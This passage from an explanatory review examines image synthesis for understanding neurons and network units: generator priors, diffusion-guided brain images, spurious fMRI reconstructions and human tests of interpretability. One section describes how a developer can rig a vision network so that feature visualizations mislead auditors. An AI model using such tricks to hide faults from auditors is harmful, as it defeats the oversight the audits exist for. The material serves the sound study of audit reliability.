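3. An electrode records the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears, and the program subtracts the background rate.
4. The ten codes with the highest rates pass unchanged into the next generation.
5. The program makes 30 more codes by combining pairs, with higher-scoring codes more likely to become parents. One parent supplies about 75% of the numbers and the other supplies the rest.
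6. Each number in a new code has a 25% chance of a random change. The program then returns to step 2 with the new generation.

An experiment could run for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

Spike counts vary even when the image stays the same. If an image produces 20 spikes on average, chance alone typically moves the count by four or five. Xiao and Kreiman simulated this variation by adding noise to units in artificial networks, then compared the genetic algorithm with a method that estimates the gradient from small changes to the code. Without noise, the gradient method produced higher activations than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's later layers. With noise, it did worse in every layer they tested and often failed to find a good image, presumably because the noise obscured the effect of such small changes.

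### Evolved images and natural ones

Most of the recordings came from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or objects. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments there, in six monkeys. This is not a count of neurons, because some recording sites picked up several neighbouring neurons and some were used in more than one experiment.

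The firing rate for the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures that the team mixed in with them stayed level or fell slightly, so a general increase in the neurons' activity does not explain the rise.

The comparison with natural images was less one-sided. In 24 of 46 experiments, the strongest responses to evolved images were significantly greater than the strongest responses to reference images. In another 21, the difference was not significant. In the remaining experiment, the site responded slightly more to photographs of someone who visited the animals daily in a mask and gown. The reference sets also contained only 108 or 2,550 pictures, whereas Xiao and Kreiman compared CaffeNet's synthetic images with more than 1.4 million photographs.

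Two checks support the idea that the evolved images reflect the neurons' preferences. The first used the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to edges at particular angles and researchers can measure the preferred angle with striped patterns. In six experiments on a seventh monkey, the angles in the evolved images correlated with the measured angles at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

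For the second check, the team searched a large collection of new photographs for those most and least similar to an evolved image, judging similarity by AlexNet's fc6 activations. The IT neurons responded most to the evolved images, less to the most similar photographs, and least to the least similar ones. An evolved image therefore helps predict responses to pictures the generator did not make. But a photograph that resembles an evolved image in one respect usually resembles it in others, so we can't tell from this check which details matter.

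Some details clearly came from the generator. A patch of the same shape appeared to the right of centre in many images, whichever neuron guided the search. Ponce and colleagues recognised it as a fault in the generator because it also appeared in some simulated searches on artificial units. Most of their electrodes were in the right half of the brain, which mainly processes the left side of the view, so for those sites they advise covering the right half of an evolved image before interpreting it.

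### Two generators for the same neuron

The patch was easy to spot because it looked the same everywhere. To find less obvious contributions, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same recording site, one with DeePSim (another name for the DGN-AM generator) and the other with BigGAN.

The two generators have very different priors. BigGAN almost always draws a realistic object, while DeePSim's images look more like textures.

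Wang and Ponce mixed the images from the two searches at random, so changes in the monkey's attention or the electrode's signal would affect both equally. Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm, with a step size suited to each generator. They kept 154 sessions from two monkeys, recorded at sites in V1, V4 (an intermediate visual area) and the posterior part of IT.

A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two generations. The last two columns of the table give the average response at the end of each search as a share of the highest average any generation reached in that session. They cover sessions in which both searches succeeded by a slightly looser criterion.

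| Area | DeePSim successes | BigGAN successes | Final response, DeePSim | Final response, BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Too few sessions | Too few sessions |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With BigGAN alone, every V1 search would have ended with a picture of an object and no good evidence that the neuron preferred it to the starting images. In posterior IT, the two generators did equally well, so the neuron's response is no reason to trust one picture more than the other.

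The two generators' pictures could look very different. For one site in posterior IT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of images excited the site about equally, and both contained a similar curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in BigGAN's picture. The brown surface shows that the site can respond this strongly without a bird or grass. Someone who saw only BigGAN's picture might have concluded that the site detected birds.

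This directly tests the generator's influence, because the neuron and the search algorithm stay the same while the prior changes. The grass may still have some effect, which an edit test on the neuron itself could measure.

Wang and Ponce also measured how much the paired images agreed. For each search, they used AlexNet's features to estimate which parts of the image best predicted the neuron's response, then compared the resulting maps. The median correlation was 0.13 for two searches at the same site and almost zero for searches at different sites.

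Pairs of whole images from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for mismatched pairs. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a matched pair is more similar than a mismatched one only about 56% of the time. A whole-image score may understate the agreement, because a shared curve in one corner hardly affects the score. But the small difference also suggests that the generator determines most of what a viewer sees.

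The second generator also changed the interpretation. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues wrote that IT neurons usually produced intact objects with several features in a definite arrangement, not just disconnected parts. The 2026 paper describes DeePSim's images as textures without coherent objects, and concludes that neurons in posterior IT respond to local patterns that can occur in many objects. A neuron might instead respond to two unrelated things, one in each generator's image, but Wang and Ponce think this is less likely because the images share patterns.

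The generators differ in architecture, training method and code, and the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. Both also learned from ImageNet, so a detail that appears in both images could still be an association the generators share. BigGAN's images excited the neurons more from the first generation, so a strong final response partly reflects a good starting point. Artificial networks are also an unreliable guide to which generator suits the brain, because their units reached higher activations with DeePSim in every layer, including the output layer.

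### Diffusion models and a third source of error

Steering a diffusion model usually requires a gradient, which a living neuron can't provide. Researchers therefore record a neuron's responses to many pictures, fit a model that predicts its response to any image, and search for images with a high predicted response. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, did this for neurons in macaque V4. They used the predicted response to guide an existing diffusion model, which doesn't need retraining for each new neuron.

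*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023) introduced BrainDiVE, a method that applies the same idea to regions of the human brain. It uses the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a collection of functional MRI scans of eight people looking at thousands of everyday photographs. These scans measure activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each person, Luo and colleagues fitted a linear map from CLIP's description of an image to the response of every voxel in the higher visual areas. Stable Diffusion then starts from noise with an empty prompt. As in EnergyDPS, each denoising step includes a push that raises the predicted response, here averaged over the chosen region.

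The team made 1,000 images for each region that responds to faces, places, bodies, words or food, and kept the 100 with the highest predicted response. A separate CLIP network sorted these into the five categories. For the two people they report, an average of 77% and 79% of the images matched the region's known preference, compared with 53% and 64% of the 100 photographs that had excited the same regions most in the scanner. The generated images are therefore clearer examples of each category, at least to a CLIP network. But the sorting network and the one inside the predictor were trained on the same collection of captioned web images, so the comparison may favour pictures made with CLIP's help.

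Luo and colleagues also compared two regions that respond to faces, the occipital face area (OFA) and the fusiform face area (FFA). People looked at a set of images for each region and judged which set had more abstract shapes or lines. For the photographs that most excited each region in one person's brain, 24% of answers named the OFA set and 21% the FFA set. For the generated images, the figures were 80% and 6%. The same Stable Diffusion model generated both sets, so the predictor must treat the regions differently. The brain may too, since earlier research had linked the OFA to simpler features of faces. But the 2023 paper reports no scans of people looking at the generated images, so the size of the difference could come from the predictor.

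Any detail in the image can come from the predictor, as well as from the brain or the generator. Suppose that the neuron in the two-pixel example responds only to the first pixel, with a weight of 1. Researchers fit a ridge regression, which keeps weights small by adding a penalty, here 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights. Because the pixels have a correlation of 0.8, the regression gives the first pixel a weight of 0.53 and the second a weight of 0.25. With the correlated prior, the search then ends at (1.47, 1.35), whereas the neuron's true weights would have given (2, 1.6). The second pixel is therefore 92% as bright as the first, instead of 80%.

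An edit test on the predictor doesn't reveal this error. Setting the second pixel to 0 lowers the predicted response by 30%, so the experimenter would conclude that the pixel matters. The real neuron's response wouldn't change, but only a test on the neuron itself can show this.

Ponce and colleagues observed such a failure at two sites in one monkey. They fitted a model to the sites' responses to natural pictures, used it to design new images, and showed those images to the monkey. The model predicted responses to natural pictures reasonably well, but overestimated responses to the designed images and underestimated responses to the evolved ones. The evolved images also excited the sites more than the designed images did, even when the researchers had used the model to search the codes of the same generator. The generator alone therefore can't explain the failure.

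Predictors still have a practical advantage, because they can evaluate any number of images without tiring the animal. The experimenter only has to show the final images to the brain that the predictor is meant to represent. Ponce and colleagues note that several groups have successfully used predictors to design images for neurons in V1 and V4.

### Checking one predictor with another

If new recordings are impossible, a second predictor can catch some errors. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used a different predictor in BrainDiVE and still produced images in the expected categories. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, went further by using a second predictor to measure the effect of their images.

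The paper that introduced Vis-Lens compared it with an earlier method, BrainACTIV. BrainACTIV fits a ridge regression that predicts a brain region's response from a photograph's CLIP embedding. The regression weights give a direction in CLIP's embedding space. Moving a photograph's embedding along this direction should raise the response, and moving it the opposite way should lower it. A diffusion model then generates an image from the altered embedding.

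Vis-Lens doesn't assume that raising and lowering the response are exact opposites. It trains a variational autoencoder on CLIP's descriptions, with one centre in the latent space for pictures that excite the region and another for pictures that suppress it. The stronger the response to a picture, the more tightly training pulls its code towards one of the centres. To alter a picture with code z, the program computes

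z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z

where μ is one of the two centres and α sets how far to move. When α is 1, every starting picture ends up with the same code. Any variety in the final images then comes from the diffusion model, and says nothing about what else the region responds to.

Both methods use CLIP to make images, so Zhao and colleagues measured the results with a predictor built on DINO, a network trained without captions. According to this predictor, Vis-Lens raised and lowered the response as intended in all seven regions they compared. BrainACTIV raised it in every region, slightly more than Vis-Lens in three of them. But when BrainACTIV was supposed to lower the response, the predicted response rose in four of the seven regions. BrainACTIV's own regression would not have revealed this failure, because moving against the regression's weights always lowers its prediction.

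Zhao and colleagues then repeated the Vis-Lens measurement with a predictor for a person they had left out. The predicted changes were still in the intended direction in all seven regions tested, and most were of similar size. The weakest result was for a region that responds to written words, where the intended decrease shrank from 0.28 to 0.09 standard deviations. The main results therefore don't depend on one person's predictor. But both predictors were trained on the same dataset, so they could share errors, and nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner. Zhao and colleagues say human experiments should come next.

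### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Related research tries to reconstruct the picture that someone is looking at from their brain activity. One model translates the activity into features such as CLIP's, and a generator turns those features into an image. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Kamitani and colleagues examined two methods that had produced impressively realistic results on NSD, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one by Ozcelik and VanRullen.

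The critics first tried both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from different categories than its training pictures. The reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested this more directly by shuffling the brain data separately for each voxel, which removed any information about the pictures. They then followed Takagi and Nishimoto's published procedure, which generated five images and kept the one most similar to the picture the person had seen. Some of the results still looked convincing. The generator made them realistic, and they resembled the original pictures because the selection step used those pictures to choose among the generated images.

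Five attempts were enough because NSD is less varied than its size suggests. The critics found that its pictures fall into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and that the test pictures come from the same groups as the training pictures. Many test pictures closely matched training pictures, even in layout. To see how much the methods relied on this overlap, the team removed one group at a time from the training data and tested the translation step on that group. The translation step often failed to identify the correct group even once.

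A property of linear regression helps to explain this result. The predicted features ŷ are always a weighted sum of the features y₁, y₂ and so on from the training pictures:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Brain activity affects only the weights, m. If the training pictures cover only a few kinds of scene, any brain activity, including noise, gives a blend of those scenes. In simulations, predictions for new groups became accurate once the training data contained enough different groups, but adding more examples of the same groups didn't help.

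Researchers often score a reconstruction by checking whether it is closer to the correct picture than to one other test picture. This can hide the problem. If the test pictures are split evenly between two categories, a method that tells the categories apart perfectly but can't distinguish pictures within a category will still be right 75% of the time.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators alone, by giving them the features of the original picture instead of features predicted from brain activity. The resulting images had the right subject but differed visibly from the originals, so even perfect brain data would not have produced a faithful copy. They conclude that the methods mostly identify a familiar category, and the generator then generates a new picture of it.

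In the same tests, an older method called iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets. That comparison is not neutral, because Kamitani helped to develop iCNN and his group collected Deeprecon. The shuffling and the removal of groups don't depend on either, so they are stronger evidence. Takagi, Nishimoto, Ozcelik and VanRullen don't seem to have published a rebuttal. The critics credit them with sharing their code and data, and mention a later report that showed three of the five images, chosen at random, which is fairer. *Seeing Without Seeing* also lists a 2025 reanalysis, by Shirakawa and Kamitani's group, of another reconstruction study.

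NSD's narrowness also matters for BrainDiVE and Vis-Lens, because their predictors were trained on it. A predictor can do well on test photographs that resemble its training photographs and still be wrong about an unusual generated image. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) uses an even narrower dataset, guiding a diffusion model with recordings from macaque IT that cover only eight object categories. Researchers could adapt the critics' test by, for example, fitting a predictor without any pictures of food and checking whether it still predicts the brain's responses to them. If it doesn't, the images it helps generate deserve little trust when they show a kind of scene missing from the recordings.

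## Deciding between a generator, a weaker prior and real images

The simplest way to see what a unit responds to is to look at the photographs that activate it most. Finding them takes no optimisation, and nobody has to work out which details a generator added. Synthesised images are worth the extra work only if people learn more from them than from photographs. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict how a unit will respond to new images.

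### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it as little as possible. The references were either synthetic images or photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

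In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without references they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 10 experts and 13 other people also did better with photographs (91%, against 72% with the same number of synthetic references), and the experts had no significant advantage.

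The synthetic images came from Olah and colleagues' method, which has a weak prior. Borowski and colleagues leave open whether other methods would do better. A generator might narrow the gap, because its images are easier to match to photographs. But people could score higher on this test without understanding the unit any better. For example, if the generator puts grass under a lawn mower, people will pick the photograph with a lawn, and they will usually be right even if the unit ignores grass.

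The two-pixel example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose someone wrongly concludes that the unit with weights (1, 0) responds only to the second pixel. If they compare two random images from the prior in which the pixels have a correlation of 0.8, they will correctly pick the one that excites the unit more about 80% of the time, because the pixels tend to be bright together. But if they compare two copies of an image with two bright pixels, one with the first pixel greyed out and the other with the second, they will always pick the wrong copy.

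Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a test that can expose such mistakes. They took photographs that strongly excited a channel of GoogLeNet and made two versions of each by covering different places with a square patch. The patch lowered the activation as much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the version that excited the channel more.

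Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image or none. People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no references. They were right 66% or 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. Two simple rules that need no references were right 63% of the time. One was to choose the version that left more of the main object visible, and the other was to choose the version whose patch hid the plainer area.

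This is evidence against a main argument for using synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from things that merely accompany them. It covers only 18 channels of one network, and each patch was 40% as wide as the picture, too large to isolate a small detail. The synthetic images again came from the method of Olah and colleagues. Using a generator might improve people's choices, since clearer pictures could help them recognise the mower, or worsen them, since added grass could lead them to the wrong patch.

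### Natural statistics without a generator

An experimenter who can't interpret the images made with a weak prior has options besides a generator. Two recent methods take statistics from real photographs and use them directly in the search.

Fel and colleagues' magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO) treats an image as a sum of wave patterns with different spacings and directions. A pattern's magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet, so closely spaced patterns (high frequencies) can't build up. The search changes only the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise before each step.

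The average magnitudes still contain the correlations between pixels, although Fel and colleagues present this as a minimal prior. With two pixels, the wave patterns are the pixels' sum and difference, and the phase is only a choice of sign. If the correlation is 0.8, the sum is on average three times as large as the difference. The best image for the unit that responds only to the first pixel is about (1, 0.5), so the irrelevant pixel is half as bright as the first, compared with 80% as bright in the earlier search with a correlated prior. In full-size images, the average magnitudes describe how smooth photographs are but contain no information about lawns, so they can't add grass to an image of a mower as a generator can.

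Fel and colleagues tested whether MACO helps people by adapting the test with covered patches to 19 classes in three networks, and analysed the answers of 174 people. MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, or by 2 when a mask hid the less important parts of each image. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right 79% of the time with the unmasked images and 75% with the masked ones. Images made with Olah and colleagues' method gave no significant improvement.

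All the units in the experiment were class outputs, so a participant only had to recognise a crocodile in the image, and the word "crocodile" might have helped as much. The team also avoided putting patches on the background, because people in a pilot study had been right 83% of the time without any images. The results therefore don't show whether MACO helps people tell a cause from its usual background.

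*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. For a class output, the references are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the pieces of photographs most relevant to that unit.

VITAL compares the activations one channel at a time and ignores their positions. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three places in the synthetic image, and 2, 8 and 4 in a reference. The program pairs them by rank, which gives the synthetic activations targets of 8, 2 and 4. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 11/3. A picture full of repeated dog faces would have too many high activations, so this loss discourages repetition.

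Matching every activation would reproduce the grass as well as the mower. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. In one of their examples, a channel that responds to the background is active in a picture of an animal but contributes little to a unit that detects ears. Whether the weighting removes the grass depends on how accurate these estimates are.

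The standard version for class outputs does not use the class unit's own weights, because its loss depends only on layers below the output. Scrambling those weights would not change the image for "lawn mower". The image shows what the earlier layers encode about photographs of mowers, including information that the class unit may not use.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods. One of them, DeepInversion, also uses feature statistics but maximises the class score as well. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It uses the same formula as Bau and colleagues' segmentation distance, but applies it to a classifier's activations. A lower FID means the images are statistically more like photographs.

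| Images | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21% | 7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 59 |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 69% | – |

VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognise. But the search copies statistics from photographs of the class, so its images should score well on all three measures even if the class unit relies on only part of what those photographs show. MACO's low scores also conflict with earlier results from Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for a ResNet. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, so such scores may depend heavily on the set-up.

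In a study with 58 people, VITAL did best on three tasks. People rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well it matched pictures that excite a hidden unit, and described an image in their own words. The second task favours VITAL, which makes its images by matching such pictures. The third is more convincing because participants weren't told the class, but it tested only class outputs, and a correct description doesn't show which details the unit uses.

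Some researchers still rely on hand-written priors alone. In *SALVE*, published in December 2025, Flovik visualised features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a small ResNet. For one feature, the search started from noise and produced round shapes, then the texture of golf balls. Flovik also edited the classifier's weights to suppress individual features. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected other classes.

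The edits show that a feature affects the classifier's output, but not whether the synthesised picture correctly shows what activates the feature. Among the photographs Flovik used, those that most activated a "tower" feature showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing the feature made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but had little effect on its recognition of churches.

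### Problems that a generator does not solve

Even a readable image can mislead people about how a network handles photographs. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a small classifier to GoogLeNet that tells photographs from images produced during a search, with more than 99% accuracy. They used it to make a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but outputs the same response as a doughnut detector during a search. The unit's visualisation therefore shows doughnuts, which it ignores in photographs. When they altered every output unit in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

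Another experiment modified a ResNet-50 by adding components that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only when the activation exceeds the natural range. Feature visualisation then produced almost the same image for all 512 units of one layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

A generator would not reliably defeat either trick. The classifier in GoogLeNet had learned to recognise images made with the method of Olah and colleagues, so it might not recognise a generator's images. But a developer who knew which generator an auditor would use could train a new classifier on its images. An unnaturally high activation is enough to trigger the silent components, and generators can produce one, as in Xiao and Kreiman's search for images that activate the "goldfish" unit. A search that stopped while activations were still within the natural range would avoid this trick.

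Most developers don't sabotage their networks, so the comparison of processing paths matters more in practice. For ten classes, Geirhos and colleagues measured how similar the activations for visualisations were to those for photographs of the same class in each layer of GoogLeNet. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and higher only near the end. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to the "cat" visualisations than to photographs of pizza.

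The images in this test also came from the method of Olah and colleagues. Images from a generator would probably score higher, but they could do so whatever the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualisation showing realistic cows on grass passes the test without revealing that the unit does not respond to cows. A picture of a cow that the generator made without any signal from the network would presumably pass too.

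Geirhos and colleagues also prove a result that applies with or without a generator. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and which images produce them. For neural networks in general, this knowledge can't guarantee better predictions of the unit's activation on other images than always guessing the midpoint.

An example with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, shows why. One unit computes x₁ and another computes 1 − x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so a search may return the same two images for both units. But the image (1, 1) gives an activation of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. A guarantee requires knowing more about the unit, for example that its activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

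This is a worst case, and participants in the forced-choice experiments predicted activations better than chance. But a viewer can't tell from the images which units behave as expected. Using a generator leaves slightly more unknown, because the search can at best find the highest activation among the images the generator can produce.

### Scores that a generator can raise

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* notes that researchers still have no accepted metric for how well people can interpret a visualisation. They use various substitutes, and a generator can improve scores on most of these without revealing more about the network.

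| Score | How a generator can raise it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, such as FID | By drawing natural-looking images for any unit | Whether the unit influenced the image |
| Recognition or quality according to CLIP | By drawing a clear, typical example of the class | Whether the unit responds to that example's details |
| Recognition by other classifiers | By drawing a clear, typical example of the class | Whether the network has faults that the others lack |
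| Activation reached | By making exciting images easier to find | Which details cause the activation |
| People's ratings | By drawing one clear subject | Whether people see the right concept |
| People's predictions for new photographs | By adding details that usually accompany the cause | Whether those details matter to the unit |
| People's predictions for edited photographs | By making the relevant details clearer | What happens with other units and edits |

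Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because they inevitably get better realism scores. They also warn that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to show a spurious feature. A low realism score can therefore indicate that the image contains something useful.

Scoring images by whether other classifiers recognise them can be just as misleading in an audit. One fault that Casper and colleagues planted made a network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. An image that exposes this fault shows a fork, so other classifiers would not call it a cicada. An image of an ordinary cicada would score higher without revealing the fault.

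The activation is the only automatic score in the table that always depends on the unit under study, but maximising it without a prior produces static. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and then its noise, the average class score for a vision transformer rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the FID worsened from 208 to 325. Reporting both numbers lets readers see how much the prior lowered the activation.

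Predictions for edited photographs are the most informative of these scores, provided that some edits separate the object from its background. An experimenter could show one group of people images made for the unit and another group images of the same subject made by the generator alone. If both groups predict equally well, the unit's signal added nothing that people can use. The same comparison works for the other scores. For example, if a picture of a mower made by the generator alone is as realistic as one made for the mower unit, the realism came from the generator.

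### Choosing by purpose

Photographs are the best place to start when forming hypotheses, preferably several that excite the unit strongly and several that barely excite it. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people were right 73% of the time with only one photograph and 91% of the time with nine of each kind. Generated images are useful when the photographs always show the same things together, or when the dataset is small. If MACO or a simpler prior already gives readable images, there is little reason to use a generator.

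An auditor looking for spurious cues can't rely on photographs alone, because the dataset may not contain the trigger. A generator helps, as it did in the tests by Casper and colleagues, but the auditor should also search with a weak prior, which may find a pattern that the generator can't draw. The auditor should then check anything suspicious in either set of images on real ones. If the developer has a reason to hide a fault, the auditor also needs evidence from the network's behaviour, because Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations are not reliable for auditing a model that someone else trained.

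To compare networks, an experimenter needs a prior that does not favour any of them. MACO has an advantage over DGN-AM here, since its magnitudes come from photographs and not from one network's features. But the prior may still suit some architectures better than others. Participants in the study by Fel and colleagues found a vision transformer harder to predict than two older kinds of network, and either the transformer or the images could be the cause. Comparing people's predictions is still better than comparing how the images look. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports such a comparison for nine networks. Larger models and datasets brought no improvement, and the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

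A claim about what causes a unit to respond needs to be tested by editing images, whichever images suggested it. Participants in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues had to guess how covering part of a photograph would affect the unit, but anyone with access to the network can measure the effect. A generator can help make the edited images, as long as control edits show that it has not changed something else that affects the unit.
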